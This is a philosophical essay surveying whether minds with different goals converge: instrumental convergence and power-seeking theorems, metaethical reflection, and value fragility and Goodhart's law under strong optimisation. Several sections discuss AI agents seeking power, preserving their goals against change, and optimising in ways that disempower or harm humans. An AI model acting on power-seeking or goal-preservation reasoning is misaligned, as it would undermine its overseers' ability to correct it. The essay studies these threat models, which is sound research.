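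Agents with different terminal goals can pursue survival and growth in the same way for years, which can make these look like goals they all share. Suppose an agent's resources double every year that it reinvests them, so that 1 unit becomes 1,024 after ten years. A saint, a torturer and a machine that calculates pi might all reinvest everything for those ten years, and an observer could not tell them apart. Then the saint would build hospitals, the torturer would build dungeons and the machine would build more hardware. An agent with goal system zero would carry on reinvesting. The other three do not share its terminal goal, even though they behaved as it did for ten years.

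### The same want and incompatible outcomes

Even if every agent wanted resources for their own sake, each might want them for *itself*. Suppose two agents have to divide everything there is. One gets a share s and the other gets 1 − s, and each cares only about its own share:

U₁ = s

U₂ = 1 − s = −U₁ + 1.

The second agent therefore ranks the divisions in exactly the opposite order from the first. Both could truthfully say "I want more resources", but they would disagree about every choice between two divisions, because "I" refers to a different agent each time. Philosophers call such wants indexical.

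Roko had already met a version of this problem on his own blog, where a reader called Carl imagined one agent that maximises suffering and another that maximises pleasure. Each finds power useful, but wants only agents with its own goals to have it. Suppose the balance of pleasure over suffering depends on how far the pleasure-maximiser's resources exceed its rival's:

| | Change for pleasure-maximiser | Change for suffering-maximiser | Change in the balance |
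|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow richer | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| A disaster hits both | −5 | −10 | +5 |

Neither agent has a reason to want both of them to grow richer. The pleasure-maximiser would even welcome the disaster, although it leaves them both poorer. Carl concluded that such agents may prefer that all agents have lower total capabilities.

Roko replied that he had been ambiguous, and had meant that a very large set of agents, "each considered in isolation", would reach the same notion of the right thing to do. The agents still converge in this sense, but this no longer implies that they would rank the same outcomes in the same way. If we put the two agents in one world, each would follow Roko's values by trying to ruin the other.

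The two agents would agree if each valued resources no matter who held them, but most agents have no instrumental reason to adopt this value. The suffering-maximiser, for example, gains nothing when its enemy gets richer. Many agents do have reason to want resources for themselves, but that want can bring them into conflict.

Agents who want resources don't always come into conflict. Two people who want only to reduce suffering don't mind which of them has the money, unless one would spend it better. Two agents with unrelated goals may get along while there is plenty for both. How much agents conflict depends on what each wants the resources for, so a shared need for resources can't replace a shared goal.

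Rawls avoids the problem because the people in his thought experiment don't know who they will be. Someone who could turn out to be either the landlord or the tenant has a reason to care how both fare. But Rawls adds this ignorance to make their choice fair. Real landlords know that they are landlords, and the usefulness of money gives them no reason to choose as if they didn't know.

### What would help and what an agent pursues

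The convergence is also open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals and the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

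*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, points out that arguments for convergence require an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, we still have to specify the alternative we are comparing it with. I am more likely to get into my house with a spare key than with no key, but not more likely than if I had left the door open.

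Thorstad mainly disputes the stronger claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Some researchers have tried to support this claim with theorems. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), shows roughly that most ways of assigning values to an agent's possible situations favour keeping its options open.

In a simplified version, an agent can shut itself down or enter a room that offers two situations it can remain in. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two situations, and in four of them the highest value goes to a situation in the room. Most of these assignments therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

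Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose that instead of shutting down, the agent can enter a network of ten harmless situations in which it does nothing but count sheep. By the same counting method, Dreamland contains the best situation in ten cases out of twelve, so under most assignments the agent does best by counting sheep. If we say that a sensible agent would see little difference between these ten situations, we can no longer draw conclusions just by counting situations.

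Thorstad also doubts that we can use such counting to predict what an actual agent will want. There may be many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the street and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make him lucky to prefer helping. His values came from learning and upbringing, which didn't pick them at random from all possible values. Natural selection doesn't pick values at random either.

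### What random goals would favour

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if its desires *were* random. He assumes that we have no reason to expect it to prefer any one possible future to another, and that we can't infer how much it likes some futures from how much it likes others. He also allows it to care about how it reaches a result. The machine that calculates pi, for instance, may dislike interrupting its calculations to gather more hardware.

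Under these assumptions, the agent choosing between any two actions is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, some are more likely than others to be its favourite, and Gallow finds three biases.

The agent tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. An action with several possible results has a value that averages them, so good and bad results partly cancel and the action is less often the best or the worst available. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

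√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is the probability of one result. For an action with a certain result this is 1, and for an even chance of two results it is about 0.71.

The agent also tends to favour actions that lead to further choices. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the first only one time in ten and otherwise wait. The same tendency can favour risking death, so it isn't a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it is much more likely to start by playing, because so many of the possible plans begin that way.

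The third bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose the agent can choose an apple or a pear, but taking a pill would make it choose the apple. It may also care whether it has taken the pill, so the possible outcomes are an apple with the pill, an apple without it, and a pear without it. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will refuse the pill two times in three.

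Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it can't be failing to take the means to a goal it has. This is persuasive when a goal simply fades, but seems less so when someone takes a pill to get rid of a goal, since she still has the goal when she takes the pill.

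Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better thinking. An agent that improves its own mind may even leave more to chance, since it doesn't know what it will choose afterwards. If an agent wants only to bring you a carton of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop and collect unneeded resources.

The obvious objection is that hardly any mind we know has desires like those of Gallow's agent. If that agent loves a future with a thousand paperclips, we can't infer that it would like one with a thousand and one. People and animals usually feel similarly about similar futures, and they want many things that take resources, such as food and shelter. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that critics could challenge how he assigned probabilities to desires, but asked which probabilities they would use instead.

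To answer him, a defender of the division has to name a class of minds. The case for convergence is quite strong for agents that need more resources to satisfy their goals better. Evolved animals often belong to this class, and selection may even have made some of them value survival or exploration for its own sake. But selection, which makes survival useful to most animals, has also made worker bees ready to give it up. A worker bee who stings a bear to defend her hive usually dies.

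### Leaving useful things intact

Wentworth and Lorell use shared means more modestly in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* (2025). They imagine someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done, but she still needs it while she is out getting cocoa. She therefore has to get the cocoa in a way that doesn't spoil her other preparations.

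The same reasoning applies to a restaurant kitchen where one cook fetches supplies and others bake. The first cook may not know exactly what the others are making, but he can guess that they need working ovens, clean surfaces and money for ingredients. If he leaves such widely useful things intact, he is unlikely to get in anyone's way.

Unlike Roko's proposal, this doesn't require anyone to value ovens for their own sake. It also explains how someone can be considerate without knowing much about what other people want. But the cooks work for the same restaurant, so each has a reason to want the others to succeed. A cook from a rival restaurant can work out what they need just as easily, and may use that knowledge to break the oven.

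Agents with different ends need some other reason to leave one another's resources alone. If they are roughly equal and expect to meet again, reciprocity may provide one. An agent that doesn't know what it will want later also has a reason to protect things useful for many purposes, but only if it expects to be able to use them itself.

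## Whether reflection would lead different minds to the same values

Minds that want different things now might come to want the same things if they learned more and thought for longer. A human and an intelligent bee disagree about killing brothers, but perhaps only because one of them has overlooked something. If all minds of some class would end up with the same values, those values would be a shared part of their goals, even if none of them held those values yet.

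Whether reflection would lead minds to the same values is a separate question from whether small differences in values matter. If the human and the bee each thought for a thousand years, they might come to agree completely, even though the slightest remaining difference would have led them to build very different worlds. Or they might never quite agree about the importance of fairness, yet each would be content with the world the other would build. Someone who predicts a harmful disagreement therefore has to show both that some difference would remain and that it would do harm.

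### Smith's claim about fully rational agents

Michael Smith gave the best-known argument for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted moral claims to be objective without assuming that mysterious moral properties exist. In his account, a person's reasons depend on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly. She imagines her options vividly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and tries to make her desires coherent.

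These conditions don't mention any particular goal, so it would be remarkable if everyone who met them wanted the same things. Smith thought there could be no reasons for action without such agreement. Otherwise, each person's reasons would depend on the desires she happened to start with, and he thought something so arbitrary couldn't justify anything. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that he meant agreement among all *possible* beings whose desires survive rational criticism. Agreement only among everyone alive, such as a shared desire for nothing but pleasure, would still be an accident.

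His main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths by reasoning.

*convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post, defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect coherent desires to converge as coherent a priori beliefs, which people can justify without observation. But coherence seems less likely to make desires converge, since the saint and her opposite are equally coherent. If it is no more likely to make a priori beliefs converge, the comparison gives us reason to doubt that those beliefs would converge, rather than to expect that desires would.

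### Tastes and ideals

Sobel (1999) objects in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that nothing in Smith's account of full rationality guarantees agreement. The simplest problem is taste. Some people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and more information or a demand for consistency seems unlikely to change that.

Smith replied that two people with different tastes can still agree about what to do in each set of circumstances, because a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, for example, but he could agree with a wine drinker that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar that sells good wine.

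Sobel considers this a strength of Smith's theory, but points out that it doesn't work for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. A clever bee might likewise want to serve the hive even if she stopped caring about it. For Smith's convergence to happen, all rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and hold the same ideals, including ideals unrelated to morality, such as wanting to dress fashionably even when one doesn't care about fashion.

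Agreement is easier to find when we describe desires vaguely. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life or avoid mistakes, but a saint and a torturer could both want these things. Even precise agreement might not end conflict, because convergence in Smith's sense allows indexical desires. As Sobel explains, two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have desires that agree in this sense.

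Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. He likes chocolate better than vanilla, and that seems to be enough to give him a reason to choose it. On Smith's view, if other rational agents turned out to want different things, Sobel would have no reason even to avoid pain.

### What past agreement shows

The history of moral argument gives Smith less support than he hoped. Sobel notes that many of the arguments that produced agreement contained errors of fact and logic. Speakers often addressed people who were in no position to object, or who already shared their moral vocabulary and upbringing. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments.

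Smith sympathised with Parfit's suggestion that ethics without religion is too young for us to tell whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics. Sobel replies that, if so, past moral agreement that relied on religious authority is poor evidence of what informed people would conclude without that authority.

Smith would need cases in which good arguments led very different cultures to agree. Even those cases would be evidence only about humans, while his claim covers every possible rational agent.

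### Smith's second attempt

Smith now accepts that his original defence failed. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers who reason excellently, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon accepts a morality of duties based on a kind of agreement between people.

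If one of them reasoned from bad premises, their disagreement would not count against convergence among *ideal* reasoners. But Smith can't say whose premises are bad without already knowing what is valuable, and he had hoped to establish what is valuable by showing that ideal reasoners agree. In 1994 he blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits he had no way to identify these faults without assuming the right answer.

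His new argument starts from the nature of agency:

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being good of that kind. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in getting its nourishment from its host. Agents form beliefs and act to satisfy desires, so they can be better or worse at being agents.
2. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that it would still do so if its situation were somewhat different.
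3. An agent is less robust if its own later self or other agents might stand in its way.
4. Ideal agents would be more robust if they all wanted everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and didn't want to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities.
5. Having these two desires is therefore part of what makes an agent ideal, so all possible ideal agents share them.

This conclusion is narrower than the one Smith defended in 1994, since ideal agents may differ in their other desires. Their shared desires would still have moral content, and a clever bee would have them too.

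The fourth step seems to be the weak one. A powerful agent would do well if only the other agents had these desires, because their restraint would protect its plans, while its own restraint would mainly protect theirs. Smith replies in effect that such an agent depends on its power and would fail in a similar situation where it had less. That is a reason for it to want others to be restrained, but not obviously a reason to be restrained itself. His argument that an agent shouldn't sabotage its own later plans is more convincing, because the agent that restrains itself is also the one that benefits.

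The agreement also comes from Smith's definition of an ideal agent, not from a prediction about reflection. The coherent Caligula would fall short of this ideal, but he might reflect for as long as he liked and never want to meet it.

### The starting point and the order of arguments

Two people who start with the same values and reason in the same way can still reach different conclusions if they hear arguments in a different order. Suppose twin sisters hold the same three principles, and their confidence is 5 in loyalty to family, 6 in relieving suffering and 7 in keeping promises. When a twin meets a case in which two principles conflict, she gives up the one she is less sure of. Her confidence in the other rises by 2 because it has survived a challenge.

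The first twin begins with a case in which her own child is slightly ill, a stranger's child is in agony, and there is only one dose of medicine. The second begins with a promise she can keep only by leaving someone in pain.

| | First twin | Second twin |
|---|---|---|
| First conflict | Family 5, suffering 6 | Suffering 6, promises 7 |
| Principles left | Suffering 8, promises 7 | Promises 9, family 5 |
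| Second conflict | Suffering 8, promises 7 | Promises 9, family 5 |
| Final principle | Suffering | Promises |

Each twin now has a consistent morality and, by her own standards, no reason to change it. If they meet, each can explain why she rejected the other's principle.

A defender of convergence can reply that a fully rational agent would consider all the conflicts together and wouldn't become more confident just because of the order in which they came up. If the twins did this, both would favor keeping promises. But the starting point would still matter, because a cousin who began with 7 for relieving suffering and 6 for keeping promises would end up favoring relieving suffering.

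Real people don't reflect by such a simple rule, and they often keep several principles and balance them. They can also reopen old questions, which might lead the twins back to the same values. However, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's general reason to expect more than one stopping point. When someone has a false belief, reality "hits back" at her wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects her choice of what to value. Yudkowsky concludes that there are many sets of values an agent could endorse on reflection. He was writing about artificial minds, but Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of humans. Similar bodies, brains and upbringings may bring human values closer together, but Carlsmith calls the claim that they would robustly converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

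### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a way for a powerful artificial mind to work out what humanity wants, so that its makers wouldn't have to write a list of human values. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B, since he would ask for it if he knew.

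The procedure extends this idea to everyone. It predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then looks for agreement among the predicted wishes. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to act where the wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He also wanted it to require less agreement to refrain from an action than to take it.

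The procedure therefore doesn't assume that humans would converge. Nearly everyone might want to cure a disease but still disagree widely about how to live, or people might agree on almost nothing. Even complete agreement would show only what humans share, because the procedure doesn't include other animals, such as bees.

The condition that people have "grown up further together" also makes any agreement harder to interpret. A shared upbringing can lead people to the same view whether or not it is well supported, which is one of Sobel's objections to relying on past agreement. Such a predicted agreement might be a good basis for living together without being evidence that reason favours the shared view.

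*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* raises a difficulty about when reflection should stop. If people stop once their morality is consistent and they no longer want to change it, they could end up with many different moralities. This test doesn't compare the result with the values they started from, so a person might become satisfied with values that would have horrified her when she began. Coherent extrapolated volition may have the same weakness.

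### Six possibilities

The computer engineer Wei Dai mapped the main positions in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. He found all of them plausible, and wrote the list partly to explain why he was less certain than other people about metaethics:

1. There are facts about what everyone should want. Civilisations that spread between the stars tend to discover them, so most intelligent beings share similar preferences.
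2. There are such facts, but only part of a typical mind can discover them and respond to them. Most intelligent beings therefore end up with some shared moral values and some values of their own.
3. No facts determine what everyone should want, but there are correct ways to turn a confused collection of drives and feelings into consistent preferences.
4. There are no such correct ways, but each person's reflection would still lead her to one result, which she can call her real values.
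5. One person's reflection could lead to many different results, depending on accidents such as the order in which she hears arguments. Only agents that are already rational have definite values.
6. There are no facts about what is rational either.

The second alternative comes closest to dividing a mind's goals into a universal part and a biological part. It requires that there are moral facts and that minds with very different ancestors all have some faculty that detects these facts and motivates them to act. Street's Darwinian dilemma makes it hard to explain how selection would have produced that faculty in humans, let alone in most species.

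Under the third alternative, even if everyone used the same correct method to make their desires consistent, a human and a bee would get different results because they would start with different desires. The twins fit the fifth alternative if the result of their reflection really depends on the order of the cases, and the fourth if considering all the cases together would always bring each person to one answer.

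Wei Dai's list concerns what agents should value, not how they should cooperate. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* points out that his first alternative therefore excludes beings that merge their preferences through a bargain. Such beings might act as if they had the same values, but they would do so because of the bargain.

### How professional philosophers divide

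Philosophers spend their careers reflecting on such questions, so their views might offer some evidence. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, conducted by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They divided much more evenly over what makes actions right. About 32 per cent favoured deontology, which centres on duties, 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics. Respondents could choose more than one.

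Respondents agreed more about some specific cases. About 77 per cent would not enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but illusory experiences, while 13 per cent would. This is close to asking people whether they want anything besides the experiences themselves, which is a question about terminal goals.

The disagreement about theories is weak evidence against convergence, because philosophers are far from fully informed, have little time, and can make a career by defending an unusual position. The survey also covered questions that its designers knew to be disputed, so its results are a poor measure of how often philosophers agree. For example, supporters of all three theories think it wrong to torture a child for fun.

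The agreement is also weak evidence *for* convergence. Most of the people surveyed had a similar education, and all of them were human. Their dislike of the experience machine might come from reasoning, a shared culture or an inherited wish for real contact with other people. The majority for realism doesn't show that philosophers agree on values either, since two realists can disagree about nearly everything that matters.

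Better evidence would come from following people who started with very different values and exchanged arguments over a long period. If their values became more similar regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments, that would support convergence, at least among humans.

### The same heuristic at different levels

Some human disagreements may be shallower than they look. In *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, Alexander (2018) suggests that people often start from the same rough rule for solving a practical problem but differ in how much they have come to value the rule for its own sake.

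His examples include sexual purity. Before modern medicine, avoiding people with many partners offered some protection against disease, though nobody understood why. Evolution and culture made people feel disgust, which they explained with the idea that some people are "impure". Some people now rely on tests and condoms and ignore purity. Others understand the medicine equally well but still think purity matters when there is no risk of disease.

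Alexander describes four levels: an explicit model of the problem, an emotion, a supposed essence such as purity, and a value that people endorse whatever its practical effects. Most people have some of each. He admits he would hesitate to touch a chair with HIV-infected blood on it, even though he knows he couldn't catch the virus that way.

If this is right, learning the facts could reduce some disagreements. People who support long prison sentences only to prevent crime should change their minds if they learn that shorter ones work as well. But facts about crime won't change the mind of someone who wants criminals to suffer whether or not it deters anyone.

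Alexander also doesn't think people should always return to the explicit model. Love of nature may have begun as a way to find food, but few people would pave over a national park because they can now get food in other ways. He applies the same reasoning to utilitarianism. Concern for others may have begun as a way to gain allies and status, and utilitarians extend it to strangers who can offer them neither. Someone who wants to punish wrongdoers as an end in itself has extended a different heuristic.

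So the heuristics' common origin doesn't give people a common goal. A utilitarian, for example, doesn't really want to help others in order to gain status. One of Alexander's readers raised a related objection by asking whether we would want to live in a communist's utopia or a devout Catholic's if each worked as promised. People who refuse may disagree about the goals and not just about how to achieve them.

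Experience can also affect the level at which someone settles. Alexander's great-grandmother, usually a kind and forgiving woman, became more vengeful after someone close to her was murdered. Perhaps she had learned something about the seriousness of murder that other people overlook, or perhaps grief had distorted her judgement. We would have to decide which before we could say what she would want on reflection.

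### Widespread, accurate and motivating

Even if people came to agree, they might agree on something bad or not act on what they believed. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether a future society would aim at what is really good, and distinguishes three conditions. The convergence must be widespread enough to include most of the people who hold power, it must be on the right view, and it must motivate them to act. A society that had convinced itself that pain was good would meet only the first condition. A ruler like Caligula who knew that his victims' pain was bad, and didn't care, would have the right view but no motive to act on it.

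The essay gives reasons to doubt that all three conditions will hold. People who agree today may agree mainly about means, since peace, health and wealth are useful for pursuing very different ideals. They may agree less once they are rich enough to pursue those ideals directly. Great wealth could also satisfy people's selfish wants and leave them with more to spend on moral aims, but those aims would not necessarily be the right ones.

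Reflection might not lead people to the same values, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be so far from what people now believe that many would refuse to learn them or act on them. If there aren't, it is hard to see why people who start with different values should all reach the same ones through reflection. The essay places more hope in compromise, in which people with different values trade so that each gets more of what matters most to them, without needing to share a goal.

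### Petersen's argument from learning one's goals

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) offers a more hopeful argument, which applies to any very intelligent mind with complicated goals. His example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. Its makers can't specify this goal completely in advance. They would have to decide, for example, whether to count a staple, a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. The machine therefore has to work out for itself what its goal is.

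Petersen argues that a machine could learn that one version of a goal is better than another by using coherence as its standard, meaning the overall fit among its possible goals and its beliefs. Any such standard would appear to be the machine's real goal, but he replies that coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks humans do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, he seems to have found a better goal and not just a better means to an old one.

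From here Petersen extends coherence to other minds:

- A coherent agent has to plan with its future selves, and avoid being at war with them like the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays.
- A machine that can copy itself has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
- It should see that it is itself a successor of its designers, so their purposes help determine what its goal is. They wanted *useful* paperclips.
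- The designers inherited goals from other people in turn, and the machine finds no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's.

The machine therefore has to make its goals cohere with those of all creatures, and Petersen thinks this kind of reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning. He grants that a coherent Caligula seems possible, so he doesn't claim that coherence alone is enough. He puts the chance that superintelligent minds would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also accepts that a mind with a simple enough goal, such as making paperclips to one exact specification, might never need to learn what it wants.

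The step from successors back to predecessors is doubtful. A woman may discover that her parents had her because they wanted someone to run the farm. This explains her existence, and perhaps some of her interests, but she needn't adopt their purpose. People who learn about natural selection don't usually adopt reproduction as their goal either.

The lack of sharp boundaries between individuals also gives little reason to expect different minds to reach the same values. There may be no exact point at which a person's successors stop being her, but a stranger can still be clearly someone else. Coherence doesn't determine how much weight each creature's goals should get, either. A machine built by clever bees might start with the good of the hive and fit everyone else's goals around it, while a machine built by humans might start with human goals. Both could reach a coherent result, as Shinger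 and Shcanlon did.

Petersen's argument works best for a mind that is unsure what it wants and already takes its goal to be whatever its makers meant. Such a mind has a reason to study its makers' purposes, and perhaps those of the people its makers cared about. A machine that calculates the digits of pi lacks that reason because its goal is already clear.

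## Whether a shared core survives strong optimisation

Suppose a human and a clever bee both want less suffering, but only the human cares about friendship and only the bee cares about the order of the hive. While neither can change the world much, the shared value may be enough for them to get along. It is less clear that the human would like a world designed entirely by the bee.

Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when agents optimise hard for them. An agent optimises hard when it searches a huge range of possible outcomes for the one that scores highest by its values. If the claim is true, two minds could share many values and each still find the other's ideal world worthless.

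### A mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky introduced the idea in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He asks readers to imagine a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the best experience and replay it forever.

Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The other makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether this second mind is possible. He claims that losing any one of several values would make the future worthless, though he doesn't say this of every human value.

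A mind must try new things to learn, but it may not need to get bored. Yudkowsky argues that most agents would explore only as much as helps them find good options. A diner who will eat out a thousand times and cares only about the food might try 20 restaurants and then go to the best one 980 times. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to the particular way evolution built us. So minds share exploration as an instrumental goal, but the terminal goal of novelty may be peculiar to humans.

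He also expects a future without human values to be dull. He rejects the hope that it would at least be strange and wonderful, because wanting a universe full of strange and wonderful beings is itself a human value, which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would lack.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness highest among the things whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. If an alien species had independently evolved just these few, he says, we might want to be friends with it. So on his own view, the number of values a mind shares with us is a poor guide to whether we would value its company or the world it builds, since a mind with nearly all our values might still build a worthless world if it lacked one of these three.

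### Train lines that share a stretch of track

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Alexander notes that people with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Measures of happiness follow a similar pattern. Scandinavian countries rank first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain, and a child who learns the word "happy" from such cases can't tell which of these measures it refers to.

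Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules learned from the same everyday cases, so they agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. If each could follow their principles without limit, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Neither would consider the other's universe a good second best. Alexander compares their moralities to train lines that share a track for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map.

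The same problem can arise within one person. Someone who follows several moralities at once will be repelled by the outcome of taking any one of them to its extreme, so she may have no settled view about which extreme her own values favour. One of Alexander's readers proposed scaling the rival moralities so that they roughly agree about ordinary cases, and then choosing the option whose lowest score under any of them is highest. This would avoid any future that is abominable by the standards of one morality, but it would also pass over futures that are excellent by the standards of most.

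### Differences between humans

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't apply to humans too. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right that such values destroy everything worthwhile, and the friends would keep them on reflection, then giving the friends unlimited power would be about as bad, by Yudkowsky's standards, as giving it to a paperclip maximiser.

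Similar values can lead to very different outcomes under strong optimisation. Classical utilitarians want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They may think in similar ways, read the same blogs and give to the same charities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each regard the other's universe as a waste.

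Carlsmith then follows the argument to an absurd conclusion. A woman's values may change a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so she should distrust even her later self and want to be dictator now. He doesn't believe this, and thinks that a great many humans would create something far better than paperclips. But anyone who argues that slightly different values lead to a worthless future has to say which slight differences have this effect, or the argument will apply to other humans as well as to AIs.

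### Small differences everywhere

Suppose Ann and Ben score every possible outcome, and that we can scale their scores so that they never differ by more than some amount ε. Ben has all the power and chooses outcome y, which he scores highest. Ann would have chosen x. Then

Ann's score for y ≥ Ben's score for y − ε ≥ Ben's score for x − ε ≥ Ann's score for x − 2ε.

If Ann's and Ben's scores for an outcome never differ by more than ε, then the outcome Ben scores highest is at most 2ε below Ann's best by her own scoring, however many outcomes he searches. For example, if her best outcome scores 100 and ε is 1, she gets at least 98.

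Ben can therefore ruin the world for Ann only if they disagree strongly about at least one outcome. The mind without boredom may agree with us about nearly every future that anyone has thought of, but it disagrees strongly about endless repetition, which it scores highest and we consider worthless. The difference between its values and ours is small only in the sense that we can describe it in a few words.

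Agreement about *nearly* every outcome is not enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, illustrate with an artificial agent that controls a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and the agent can let each go straight on or make it turn:

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
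| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four outcomes but still causes the crash. Each additional switch doubles the number of outcomes, so at a large junction an agent could agree with the humans about almost all of them and still be wrong about one that is fatal.

Cross and colleagues prove something similar for worlds that can vary continuously. Suppose engineers approve an agent if it disagrees noticeably with humans about less than some tiny fraction of possible states. However tiny the fraction, some agent that passes the test will aim for the state that humans consider worst. They prove this by taking human values and adding a very thin spike of high value at that state. They admit that such values aren't very natural, and they prove only that they exist,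 without estimating how likely an agent is to have them.

### The best of a million options

Alexander's example of arms and grips suggests less danger than his example of rats and hymns. Suppose Ann's and Ben's scores for options each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. If Ben picks his favourite from a million options, it will score about 4.9 by his standard, and Ann can expect it to score 0.9 times as much by hers, or about 4.4. Her own favourite would score about 4.9. Ben probably won't choose that one, but an option that scores 4.4 is among her top half-dozen or so. With a billion options, she can expect Ben's choice to score about 5.5, compared with about 6.1 for her favourite.

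So two sets of values can rank different options highest without much loss of value. But this result depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large disagreements extremely rare. Suppose instead that Ben agrees exactly with Ann about every option except one, chosen at random, to which he adds 100 for a reason that means nothing to her. The correlation between their scores is now about 0.995, higher than before. But Ben will choose that option, and its expected score for Ann is 0, which is only average.

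Carlsmith describes a general argument of this kind. Two agents with similar values may rank familiar options similarly, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger range of options, where their rankings may no longer match. The option that one agent likes best is then like a random draw for the other. In Ann's case a random draw is an average option, but a random arrangement of all matter and energy would contain almost nothing that people want.

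Mathematicians have studied when this happens under the name Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the real goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, aiming at the measure does very little harm. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are relatively common. Then, among the top-scoring options, those that score higher on the measure tend to achieve less of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which the goal stays below its maximum, from a strong form, in which it falls to its minimum. By that standard, Ann's average option is a weak case and the train crash is a strong one.

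*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that any realistic training of a general-purpose AI system leaves some gap between the goal its makers intended and the one it pursues, which could lead to the strong form. To estimate how much harm to expect, we would also need to know how often very large disagreements occur, and nobody knows this for a human and a bee.

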